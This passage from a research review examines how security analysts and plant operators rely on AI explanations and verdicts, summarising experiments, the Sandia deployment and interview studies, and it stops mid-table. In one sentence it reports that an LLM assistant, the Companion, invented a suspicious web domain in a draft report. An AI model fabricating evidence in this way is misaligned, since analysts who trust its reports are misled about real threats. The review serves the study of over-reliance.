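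Intrusion alarms can fall far below these thresholds. In the earlier base-rate example, only about 1% of alarms were real, so an explanation that made every alarm a little more convincing would do much more harm than good. People would presumably become more sceptical of a detector with so many false alarms, but perhaps not sceptical enough. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with the help of two AI models. One was trained on too many cases of dengue fever and suggested that disease too often. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on this biased model than on the other one.

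He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju measured trust with three scales. The dashboard and the simpler, rule-based chatbot raised scores for how understandable and predictable the system seemed, but not for reliability or general trust. Yet RSR halved with the dashboard, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed most of the problem.

The researchers suspect that explanations gave people the illusion of understanding the model. The results from the group with the language-model chatbot fit this account. People in that group could ask anything and received fluent answers, but they were the worst at identifying which inputs most influenced the model, behind people who used a dashboard or a fixed menu of questions.

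### A trial with 167 security analysts

Professional analysts might be harder to mislead than members of the public judging loans. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent used in the trial.

Each analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless. The control group worked without AI. A second group saw an AI agent's verdict on screen and could open a short written explanation. They also knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third group did not know that AI was involved, but the agent had ordered their emails with suspected attacks first.

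The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue. One was a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared, and the other was a harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. Each false verdict came with an explanation that seemed to fit the email, so analysts could detect the error only by examining the email itself.

| Type of email | AI group | Control group | *p* |
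|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged by the agent: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% | .367 |
| Harmless, cleared by the agent: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% | .009 |
| Harmless, but flagged by the agent: analyst missed the error | 54% | 48% | .568 |
| Malicious, but cleared by the agent: analyst missed the error | 46% | 17% | .001 |

The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its results measure how often analysts reached the same conclusion on their own. When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts with AI were almost three times as likely as the control group to miss it. They could see the email, its links and its attachments, and catching an attack earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless email.

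Their behaviour may have been rational. The agent had cleared 20 emails in each queue, 19 of them correctly. Compared with the control group, the average analyst with AI wrongly flagged about four fewer harmless emails (21% of 19) and missed 0.29 more attacks, which is about 14 false alarms avoided for each additional missed attack. An office might accept that trade for phishing emails, but a water company might not accept it for pump commands.

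Unlike with this agent, analysts using an intrusion detector that only raises alarms do not normally review the traffic it considers harmless. The third row of the table, where the agent flagged something harmless, is therefore more relevant to such detectors. Analysts with AI did no better at recognising this false alarm than those without it. However, each analyst saw only one planted error of this kind, so the trial could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

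The trial also cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because no group saw the verdicts without them. The verdict, the explanation, the stated accuracy and the order of the emails could all have contributed to the result. Bono's comparison of error rates leaves out the third group, which would have shown how much of the result was due to the order alone.

That group did help to explain the increase in productivity. If analysts reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged, they would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. About 83% of this gain came from not reviewing the other emails, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. For a team with too many alerts, a good filter may therefore help much more than a good explanation.

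### Whether the style of explanation matters

In Rajhans (2025), *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security classified simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Every participant used four styles of explanation:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
- a written reason of two or three sentences
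- a counterfactual, such as a statement that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a threat list
- a hybrid, with a confidence bar and a written reason that participants could open.

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert, seconds | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
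| Trust, 0 to 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the hybrid was less work. Counterfactuals took about three seconds longer per alert than a confidence bar, or almost eight hours over 10,000 alerts.

The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can't show that any style was better than no explanation. Accuracy is also based on only four alerts per person and style, of which participants got an average of 2.6 right with the confidence bar and 3.3 with the hybrid. Rajhans varied the order of the styles but does not report whether the alerts were also rotated between them, so one style may have had easier alerts than another.

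The paper presents its trust scores as "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire on how much people trusted the system. Calibration would mean that people trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and the paper does not report how often the AI was right. It also calls the decisions that people changed with the hybrid "justified", although its definition counts every change, including one from a right answer to a wrong one. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends treating the findings as preliminary because the sample was small.

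Participants read the written reasons quickly, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that wording had a similar effect in a phishing experiment. Each of the 34 participants judged six emails, three alone and three with a language model they could question. When the model gave a definite answer, the odds that they followed it were about 4.8 times as high as when it hedged. The effect did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

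*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) also found that people sorting simulated security alerts were more likely to accept assertive recommendations. Participants who met a misleading recommendation early kept overruling the AI even after it improved, while others gradually stopped checking. These findings are hard to weigh because the methods and results omit the number of participants. The paper also describes everyone as receiving the same alerts in the same order, which leaves no obvious comparison group without an early error.

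A chatbot might still be useful for finding information. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo et al., 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard in an experiment where 134 industrial decision-makers used factory data to complete three tasks of increasing difficulty. The chatbot reduced mental workload and saved time on the easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface consistently made participants more accurate. The researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each interface, but did not test whether they would reject a wrong recommendation.

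### Smaller experiments with intrusion alerts

Tariq and colleagues also ran an experiment on intrusion detection with 24 cybersecurity students and researchers who had never done the task. Each judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with help from GPT-4. With GPT-4's help, they caught 75% of intrusions, up from 59%, and 78% of their alarms were real, up from 73%.

Participants corrected 14 wrong answers after talking to the model. In five cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in six they ignored correct advice. They therefore followed correct advice in 14 of the 20 cases where it could have helped, a pooled RAIR of 0.70. The paper does not report how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice, which is needed to calculate the RSR. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The model was outright wrong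 in only 13% of its responses and inconclusive in 31%, so the experiment gave few chances to observe over-reliance.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tried to help people by showing them less. Their assistant selects the groups of network features that seem most relevant to an alert. In the experiment, 13 people who were not security analysts classified four alerts with all the features, four with the assistant's selection and four with a selection they could change:

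| | All features | AI's selection | Selection users could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| False alarms recognised | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust score | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The second row is the most encouraging result in these experiments on overruling false alarms. But each person saw only one false alarm in each condition. Seven of 13 people recognised it with the AI's selection of features, and none did without that selection. The alerts were similar across conditions but not identical. People who saw all the features apparently had SHAP explanations too, so the experiment tests the choice of features rather than the effect of having an explanation.

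Trust fell slightly while accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. Analysts trusted the interface with all the features most, so a team choosing by trust would have picked that one. Tiredness may partly explain the drop in accuracy when users could change the selection, because that condition always came last.

*Human-Centric Machine Learning Intrusion Detection for Smart Grid SCADA Systems* (Okpara) reports the experiment that comes closest to control-room conditions. Twelve cybersecurity professionals sorted alerts in a simulated SCADA system, which operators use to supervise equipment spread over a large area, such as a power grid. Six used a plain console, and six used a dashboard with colour-coded risk levels, the three most influential features of each alert, and a queue ordered by risk.

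According to the paper, people given explanations overruled 85% of one detector's false alarms, compared with 40% for those without them. This would be a very large benefit, but the paper does not report the number of alarms behind these percentages or how often people overruled real alarms. The dashboard also changed several things at once, so the improvement may come from the colours or the sorting rather than the explanations.

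Other results in the paper are flawed. It reports seven fewer false alarms per 100 alerts, but the false-alarm rate fell from 6.2% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The statistical test compares three models instead of the 12 people, and its result is not significant at the usual level (*p* = .07). The paper attributes good usability and workload scores to the dashboard, but lists scores for all 12 participants when only six had used it. An experiment with so few people would need much clearer results to guide a utility's choice of product.

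### Remedies for over-reliance

The simplest remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. All the participants in the loan study did this, and also named the three factors that had influenced them most. But those with the language-model chatbot kept only 11% of their correct answers when the AI's advice contradicted them. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still help somewhat, but it does not protect people from a persuasive explanation afterwards.

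Deciding first also takes up much of the time that explanations are meant to save. A team with 10,000 alarms could not do this for every one, but it is more realistic for the few that could lead someone to stop a pump or isolate a controller.

Another approach is "evaluative" AI, which presents evidence for and against each possibility instead of arguing for one verdict. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju tested a version in which a chatbot compared the model's reasons with the factors the person had named. RSR was 0.26 with this feature and 0.23 with the same chatbot without it, which was not a significant difference, and 0.57 without explanations. But their version still showed the AI's verdict, so a system that withheld it might do better. Singh and colleagues withheld the recommendation and showed evidence for and against each type of attack, but they did so in all three conditions, so their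 results cannot show whether it helped.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest slowing operators down when a model has low confidence, by requiring them to match its claim to a specific pattern in the data before they can confirm a countermeasure. They have not tested this, and it would not address errors the model makes with high confidence, which their experiment deliberately included.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people see a supporting explanation only when their trust in the AI is low, and must wait 15 seconds before deciding. This is meant to persuade people who are too sceptical without making everyone else more credulous. The researchers count both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted advice, which matters because a remedy can easily reduce one by increasing the other. A 15-second wait would be reasonable for most decisions in a plant, but over 10,000 alarms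 it would add almost 42 hours.

The analysts in Bono's experiment knew that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, but they still missed almost half of the planted attacks among those verdicts. A general error rate is easy to provide, but it doesn't show which verdicts to doubt. Knowing the rate may even have encouraged the analysts to accept the verdicts, since a 95% chance of being right sounds reassuring.

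Bono proposes not sending analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. This would save a lot of time, but the analysts with AI caught 54% of the planted attacks that the agent had cleared, and under this proposal they would have caught none. A team could instead have analysts review a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. The control group, which worked without AI, caught 83% of these attacks, so a blind review should give a better estimate of how many the agent misses.

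Teams could also plant false alarms in training, as Bono did in the trial, and measure how often people accept real alarms and overrule false ones. If Malamas and Koutras are right about early errors, an exercise that begins with several false alarms could leave operators too sceptical. Teams would do better to mix real and false alarms from the start and tell people afterwards which were which.

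CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend checking the AI against another source, such as a second sensor. Bono's results suggest that making that source available is not enough, because the analysts had the original emails and many still followed the agent. For an alarm about a water tank, the procedure could require the operator to enter the level from an independent gauge before the software shows its explanation. None of these experiments tested such a rule, but it would give the operator a reading from the plant to compare with the AI's explanation.

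## Explanations in a working security team

In an experiment, the explanation is usually part of the task. Analysts in a working security team, however, have a queue of alerts and several other sources of information, and an explanation can affect their decisions only if they choose to open it.

### The Sandia deployment

The most direct evidence on whether analysts do this dates from 2022, before language-model assistants were common. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues described a deployment by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They studied an established team of 11 analysts in a large organisation, who took weekly turns as the main incident responder. A classifier labelled files, such as PDFs, as malicious, benign or uncertain. The analysts reviewed the resulting alerts and escalated the few that needed deeper investigation.

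The classifier's label appeared in the incident tracking system, where the analysts did most of this work. To see the reasons for the label, they had to switch to a separate file-scanning program. That program already offered a basic explanation, and the researchers introduced a clearer one, a bar chart of SHAP scores for the ten most influential features. Features that suggested malware had red bars, and those that suggested a harmless file had green bars.

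The researchers logged the analysts' use of the explanations without interrupting them. They added code to the scanning program that recorded clicks and cursor movements over the explanation. They used the tracking system's existing records to find who had viewed each case, when, and whether anyone had promoted it. They replaced usernames with aliases and matched the two sets of records file by file.

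The logs cover 36 days with the old explanation and 43 days with the new one. In that time the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17:

| | Old explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted cases | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation opened | 2 (22%) | 2 (25%) |
| Cases where the classifier gave a verdict | 9 | 7 |
| Analysts agreed with the verdict | 9 | 6 |
| Average time open, cases with an opened explanation | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

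The analysts opened few explanations in either period. With only eight cases, the true opening rate for the new chart could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. That range is too wide to tell from the logs whether the new chart was more popular than the old one.

The table also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that the analysts did not promote, where an explanation could save the most time. The researchers write that analysts rarely used the tool, but they do not report how often analysts opened it for these alerts.

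### What the logs show about accuracy, time and trust

Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a verdict. This agreement does not show that they relied on it appropriately, because nobody independently established whether the classifier was right or recorded what the analysts thought before they saw its verdict.

The analysts overruled the classifier only once, on a file it had marked as benign. They had viewed the case 85 times, more than any other, and were still investigating it when the researchers compiled their results. None of them had opened the explanation, so they relied on other information to overrule the classifier.

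Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not improve decision accuracy. They base this on the four cases in which analysts opened an explanation, two from each period. The analysts agreed with the classifier in three of them, and in the fourth it was uncertain. An effect in either direction would have been almost impossible to detect.

The times are no more informative. The average for the new explanation is high because one of its two cases stayed open for 23 hours. Times across all promoted cases ranged from 30 seconds to 21 days and include periods when nobody was working on the case.

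The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a 16-question survey, but only one of the 11 analysts completed it, despite several reminders. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same deployment, nevertheless described the tools as "increasing trust". A single response cannot support that claim, and the 2022 paper describes increased trust only as an aim.

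### Why analysts did not open the explanations

The first reason the researchers give is that the chart was in a collapsible menu outside the main screen, so opening it took extra steps. They held a one-day training session to make up for this, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they had not used the tool because they missed the session.

A better location might not have been enough, because the analysts' job was to decide whether a file was dangerous, not to check the model. The classifier was one of several detectors, which often gave conflicting results, and working out why one detector had produced its result could take longer than examining the file. The researchers had assumed that understanding the model would help with triage, and they now call this "a false premise".

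The third reason, which is plausible but harder to establish, is that the analysts already trusted the classifier and had little motive to question it. The main evidence is the high rate of agreement, which could have other causes. The logs record that analysts left the chart closed but not their reasons, and the survey that might have settled the question failed.

Analysts who did open such a chart might not have learned much from it. Some of the feature names at Sandia, such as "pdf text keyword view", were obscure to anyone who had not worked on the model. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Suh, Li and colleagues added SHAP and LIME to a tool that helps analysts test software (*More Questions than Answers?*, 2024). The tool predicted whether a program contained machine learning and highlighted the words that counted for or against the prediction. Sometimes SHAP marked a word as strong evidence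 for the prediction while LIME marked it as strong evidence against, which confused users. Some users also expected the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. These are impressions from demonstrations, not results from a formal evaluation or usage logs.

### The people who maintain the model

After the disappointing result with analysts, the Sandia researchers interviewed three people who maintained the classifier. One had helped create the models, one was a former analyst who tried to make them more usable, and the third trained and updated them every week or month.

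Checking the model is central to this work. The maintainers look for wrong predictions and borderline cases, decide whether each file is malicious, and then decide whether to add it to the training data. An explanation can help with the last step by showing which features led the model to a wrong prediction and whether it needs new ones. For example, one user in the study by Suh and colleagues asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which are common in all kinds of Python programs.

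All three maintainers said the chart lacked the classifier's confidence in its verdict, without which they would find it hard to evaluate. The interviews produced several other requests:

- the combined weight of all features for and against the verdict, since the ten on the chart were a small part of the total
- plain definitions of the features
- the part of the file that had triggered each feature
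- similar files for comparison.

The third request might help analysts most, because it would point them to evidence they could inspect. But three interviews in one organisation are a small basis for designing a product, and the researchers did not later log whether maintainers used the explanations.

The interviews also revealed a possible problem with retraining. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If analysts simply accepted its verdicts and maintainers treated those decisions as correct, the model could be retrained on its own mistakes. Maintainers would need to check a sample of cases independently to rule this out.

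### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most later field studies concern assistants based on language models. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common queries, at 31%, were about computer commands, and analysts typically asked what a particular command did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text.

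These analysts wanted explanations of the evidence in front of them rather than of a detector's verdict. But GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems, so analysts could not have used it to find out why a detector had raised an alarm. Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 belonged to the low-usage group. The researchers did not assess whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so the logs cannot show whether analysts noticed wrong ones. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has announced a follow-up that will compare two years of logs with analysts' accounts of their experience.

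The closest successor to the Sandia study comes from a university SOC. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant called the Companion, which looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. They compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. The analysts reused at least part of the text in 91% of cases but kept the verdict in only 67%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

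| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts did not simply accept what the Companion wrote, and often relied on local knowledge that it lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign involved a type of network tunnel that students commonly set up on their own devices. Of the seven alerts that changed from malicious to benign, the researchers considered one a clear error by the Companion and the other six matters of judgement.

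The first row is less reassuring because analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, and nobody independently checked whether any of those alerts was a real attack. If analysts missed attacks that the Companion had labelled benign, as they did with the agent in Bono's trial, there would be no record of it in these logs.

Analysts seem to have valued evidence they could check more than the Companion's reasoning. In its first four weeks, the Companion summarised its findings in text, and analysts used it for only three of the 108 alerts. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand to verify the findings. The researchers then made the Companion attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, such as a reputation service's entry for a suspicious address. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later cases, and in the last four weeks they used the Companion for 48% of all alerts.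 Some of this growth may have other causes, because the researchers also changed the report layout and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the Companion.

The screenshots avoided two of the problems at Sandia because they appeared in the draft the analyst was already working on and showed evidence that analysts normally had to include in their reports. The language model cannot invent the contents of a screenshot, though a screenshot can still support a wrong verdict.

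Analysts rarely questioned the Companion. They sent it a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 cases, and the researchers counted just one request to explain its method or source. Demand for explanations may be higher than this count suggests, because the screen showed every step of the investigation and the study did not report how often analysts read the steps. One analyst discovered that the Companion had invented a suspicious web domain, but only by asking where the domain had come from.

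### Why logs of real use are scarce

Ndichu and colleagues found that only nine of their 87 core studies had evidence from real operations. They also found very few well-documented negative results. The Sandia paper is unusual in reporting that its tool failed with the intended users. Experimenters often leave field testing to later work, as Rajhans did in calling for larger studies in real SOCs.

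Secrecy is one obstacle. Banstola and colleagues could not publish their logs because the logs contain details of security incidents. They also withheld the Companion's code and instructions, which show what the SOC checks and therefore what it might miss. Public datasets do not replace such logs. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the largest one they reviewed covers a million incidents but does not record how analysts investigated them.

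Researchers also need permission to work inside a security team. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, 2026) spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and depended on a senior insider to get approvals. When the study ended, the company had still not approved one tool's automatic access to internal data. Their tool for finding the root cause of incidents logged its use, but the paper supports its claim of sustained adoption with observations and quotations instead of usage counts.

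Even with full access, useful cases accumulate slowly. The Sandia team recorded four opened explanations for promoted cases in 79 days. At that rate, collecting 50 would take about 2.7 years, and both the model and the team would probably change in the meantime. The researchers could add their own logging because the organisation had built both programs. A team that uses commercial products might have to rely on the vendor's records.

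These problems are worse in OT because attacks there are rare. No study seems to have published logs of operators using explanations in a working plant. A utility could start collecting such logs with false alarms and equipment faults, which are more frequent than attacks, and record whether the operator opened the explanation and what they did next.

Counting openings would still not measure appropriate reliance. To measure that, a team would have to collect two judgements per alarm, as the loan study did, and later establish what had happened. Collecting the judgements would interrupt people at work, and the Sandia researchers used logs to avoid such interruptions. A team could ask for judgements on only a small random sample of alarms that don't need an urgent response.

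## Interviews and surveys of practitioners

Interviewers can ask analysts why they didn't open an explanation, which logs seldom show. They can also reach people in plants that would never let researchers install logging software. But people describe what they think they do or would want, which may differ from what they do on shift.

Most of the interview studies are small, which makes them fairly good at finding common problems but poor at measuring how common those problems are. If one practitioner in ten has a particular problem, a random sample of 18 people has a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) of including nobody with it, and a sample of seven has a 48% chance. The samples are also not random, and people who answer a researcher's message may have stronger views on AI than their colleagues.

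### How control system staff handle alarms

AI can detect attacks on control systems in tests, but few plants use it. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) investigated why in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* by interviewing 18 people who work on protecting these systems. An earlier poster from the same project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describes the interviewees as engineers, vendors, consultants and others who deal with alarms, so the results do not come only from people who operate industrial processes.

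Alarm work at their sites had three stages:

1. Before an incident, staff set up the detection system and decide what should raise an alarm.
2. During an incident, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response.
3. Afterwards, they analyse the data and improve the alarm rules.

Research on AI has concentrated on detection, but the interviewees often struggled with later tasks such as diagnosis. The tank example suggests why diagnosis is harder. A single comparison with a limit can show that the level is too low, but the cause could be a failed sensor, a leak, a closed inlet valve or an attacker, and each needs a different response. Telling these causes apart may take a maintenance schedule, a network log or somebody standing next to the tank. A plant with workable alarm limits may therefore gain little from a model that only raises more alarms, even if it is more accurate.

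Fung, Zeng and Bauer propose that developers also build AI tools for diagnosis and for improving alarm rules. Their 2024 test on known attacks suggested that attribution methods may be best suited to work after an incident.

One barrier to adoption is that plants collect too little data. The tank in the example would overflow in about four minutes. A plant that stores one level reading every ten minutes might have no record of the attack, so neither a model trained on those records nor a later investigation could trace it.

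Another barrier is low trust in vendors' technology. A built-in explanation may do little to raise that trust, because an operator who doubts the vendor has the same reason to doubt its explanation. The poster also lists technical capability and regulatory requirements as obstacles.

Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that demonstrate how a model works. An engineer could, for example, replay the day a level sensor failed, check whether the model identifies that sensor, and then change a reading to see how the ranking changes. A pilot would also measure the model's error rate at that plant, which a benchmark cannot do. If the vendor demonstrates only successes, trust will rise whether or not the model is good, so a useful pilot would include false alarms and wrong explanations and record whether staff notice them. The interviews could not test whether pilots improve decisions.

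### How many components to show

In their 2024 paper on attributions, Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven practitioners about how useful an imperfect list of suspects would be. They recruited the participants through LinkedIn and employers that run control systems. Most were security engineers, consultants or managers. Only one, who supervised operators of unmanned vehicles, had a job title close to operator. All seven had experience with rule-based anomaly detection, and four had experience with machine learning.

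Each participant saw a sample output for an attack on SWaT, the water treatment testbed. It listed sensors and actuators with their current values and attribution scores, with the highest scores first. The researchers varied the length of the list and the miss rate, which is how often the manipulated component would not be on it. Participants rated each combination from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table gives the average ratings, with the miss rates in brackets:

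| Inputs shown | Low miss rate | Medium miss rate | High miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.86 (20%) | 2.00 (40%) | 1.29 (70%) |
| 5 | 4.14 (10%) | 2.57 (30%) | 1.57 (50%) |
| 10 | 4.29 (5%) | 2.86 (20%) | 1.57 (40%) |
| 20 | 4.43 (5%) | 3.14 (10%) | 2.14 (30%) |
| All 34 | 2.43 (0%) | – | – |

At the medium level, usefulness rose from 2.00 for two inputs to 3.14 for twenty, while the miss rate fell from 40% to 10%. Participants seem to have accepted longer lists to get fewer misses, since they usually rated the shorter of two lists with the same miss rate at least as highly. With a 10% miss rate, for instance, five inputs scored 4.14 and twenty scored 3.14.

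A weakness of that comparison is that participants may have judged each rate against the others for the same list, and 10% was the best of the three rates for five inputs but the middle one for twenty. The sample is also too small for small differences to be meaningful. If one person changed one rating by a point, the average would move by 0.14, so two such changes would account for the difference between 2.86 and 3.14.

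The list of all 34 inputs scored low, although it contains everything on the shorter lists in the same order and an operator could stop reading after the twentieth row. Participants found it less useful than the top twenty with a 10% miss rate, probably because a list of every component doesn't show where to stop.

Fung and colleagues conclude that their best method, which combines several attributions, would be moderately useful. They later found that its accuracy on SWaT roughly matched the medium miss rates, and that plain ranking by prediction error roughly matched the high ones. At the medium level, only the list of twenty inputs reached "moderately useful". Twenty is more than half of the 34 inputs, and a random choice of twenty would miss the manipulated component only 41% of the time. In a plant with several hundred signals, a list of twenty would cover a much smaller share, and its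 miss rate might be much higher.

The researchers recommend showing 10 to 20 inputs. One participant preferred at most ten, with a minimal error rate, depending on how much work it takes to test each one. Another wanted a short list because checking each false lead takes effort. A reasonable design would show ten, let the operator open the next ten, and display how often each list has contained the true cause at that plant. Ten may be too many if checking a component means a two-hour drive to a pumping station.

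The survey covered only a real attack, so the ratings do not apply to false alarms. Three of the seven complained that such alarms had sent operators on "wild goose chases".

### How SOC staff judged SHAP and LIME

Many analysts who review network alerts already get alerts with a readable reason. These alerts come from signatures, which are hand-written patterns for known attacks, and a signature's author can usually link it to a report on the attack. *Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) compared these alerts with machine-learning alerts in interviews with ten people who worked in or supported a SOC.

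Both alerts were for a scan by an intruder looking for open ports. The signature fired when one address sent more than 50 connection requests in a second. The machine-learning alert came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with a SHAP explanation and with a LIME explanation. Each explanation consisted of a table of the three highest-scoring features, a summary of the training data and a short text.

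Participants found the signature detailed and easy to understand, as expected from people who used signatures every day. They thought the machine-learning alert gave a better overview of the data but too little explanation or control for making a decision. It also required more knowledge, and they could not see how to influence the model's future predictions. They did not expect either kind of alert to save them time.

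One participant nevertheless said SHAP and LIME pointed to features they would never have thought to check. Eriksson and Grov count this as a benefit, and it may be, but an unfamiliar feature can also be a shortcut the model learned from its training data. One of the top SHAP features was a time-to-live value of 254 (time-to-live limits how many network hops a packet can make), which may reflect how the dataset's creators generated their attacks. The participants had no traffic from another network to check whether such features also indicate attacks there.

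Many participants also wanted to understand the model as a whole. This surprised the researchers, who had assumed analysts needed reasons only for single alerts and that global explanations were for developers. Analysts may want to know what a model generally reacts to before they decide how much attention to give its alerts, much as they learn which signatures are noisy.

The interviews began with a more general question about what makes a good alert. One answer was that "a good alert is relevant, meaning that you can act on it". Participants also asked for:

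- what triggered the alert and which attack technique the detector was looking for
- which traffic is internal, which services are running, and where the sensor sits relative to the firewall
- earlier investigations of the same type of alert
- how often the signature or model has been right in the past, and who developed it
- an example of the attack to compare with the current case.

Most of this information comes from network diagrams, old tickets and threat reports, so a SOC could add it to alerts from any detector without using SHAP or LIME.

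In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh asked nine experts to assess an intrusion detector with LIME explanations. More than half considered it reliable and a third were unsure. Their opinions on the explanations and on whether to trust the model also varied. The experts were three academics, three machine-learning engineers known from the modelling-competition site Kaggle, two regular contributors to the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a cybersecurity engineer active on GitHub. They were well placed to judge how the model was built, but the researchers recruited none of them as working SOC analysts or plant operators.

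The LIME explanation in the paper also does not seem to come from the paper's detector. The detector only separates normal from anomalous traffic and relies mainly on the number of bytes sent and received, but the example attributes a "Botnet" verdict to the number of forward packets and the spread of packet lengths, which are features typical of a different dataset. In any case, a panel's opinion of reliability cannot replace a test, and the 99% accuracy on a benchmark may have influenced the experts more than the explanation did.

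### Why analysts leave available tools unused

Some security teams have AI tools but do not use them. In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) interviewed 15 people at a large international financial organisation, including security analysts, data scientists and department leaders. The organisation employed its own data scientists to build and improve such tools.

The interviewees named several barriers, including distrust of the AI's output, models they could not interpret, weak channels for feedback, lack of knowledge and fear for their jobs. The researchers classified these barriers using a theory of why people resist innovations. The theory distinguishes functional barriers, such as a tool that does not fit existing work or offers too little benefit, from psychological ones, such as a threat to someone's professional identity.

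Slavova and Zhauniarovich attribute the low use mainly to human resistance and organisational problems, and less to technical limits. These causes are hard to separate. If an analyst distrusts a tool because it is often wrong, the problem is technical and the distrust is justified. A missing feedback channel is also partly a design fault, since an analyst who corrects the same mistake every week has little reason to continue. Without error rates for the tools, nobody can tell how much of the resistance was reasonable.

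The evidence of low use is also thin, because it comes from a short informal poll in the department that the researchers do not treat as a systematic survey. They recommend that organisations measure use regularly and independently, and logs like those at Sandia would be one way to do so. Low use alone reveals little about trust, since the Sandia analysts apparently ignored explanations because they trusted the classifier, while these analysts avoided whole tools partly because they did not trust them.

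The proposed remedies include simpler explanations suited to analysts' needs, career mentoring to reduce worries about jobs, and closer collaboration between analysts and data scientists. Explanations address only some of the barriers, because a clear explanation of the tool will not reassure an analyst who fears that it will replace her.

False alarms can also make people stop using a tool, even one that explains its alerts. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three interviewees received emails about possible anomalies but had come to ignore them because of false alerts. Any explanation in those emails would go unread. The researchers also found that 80% of the industry papers they identified from the previous three years applied AI that the papers' own authors had developed, but only two of the companies interviewed used AI they had developed themselves. Four others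 bought commercial AI, which leaves staff dependent on the vendor's explanations.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich list three comparable interview studies from the US, South Africa and Qatar's banking sector, with 9 to 11 participants each. The US participants expected people to remain the main decision-makers because of AI's limits. The Qatari participants raised the issues of regulatory compliance and compatibility with legacy systems, which are also familiar problems in OT.

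### Surveys of AI in OT from 2026

Larger surveys can estimate how many organisations use AI, but the estimates depend heavily on the question asked. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) summarises a Takepoint Research survey that provides the most detailed figures for OT security. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Claroty, also a vendor, reports a survey of 2,000 managers and executives in *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say…* (2026).

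| What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
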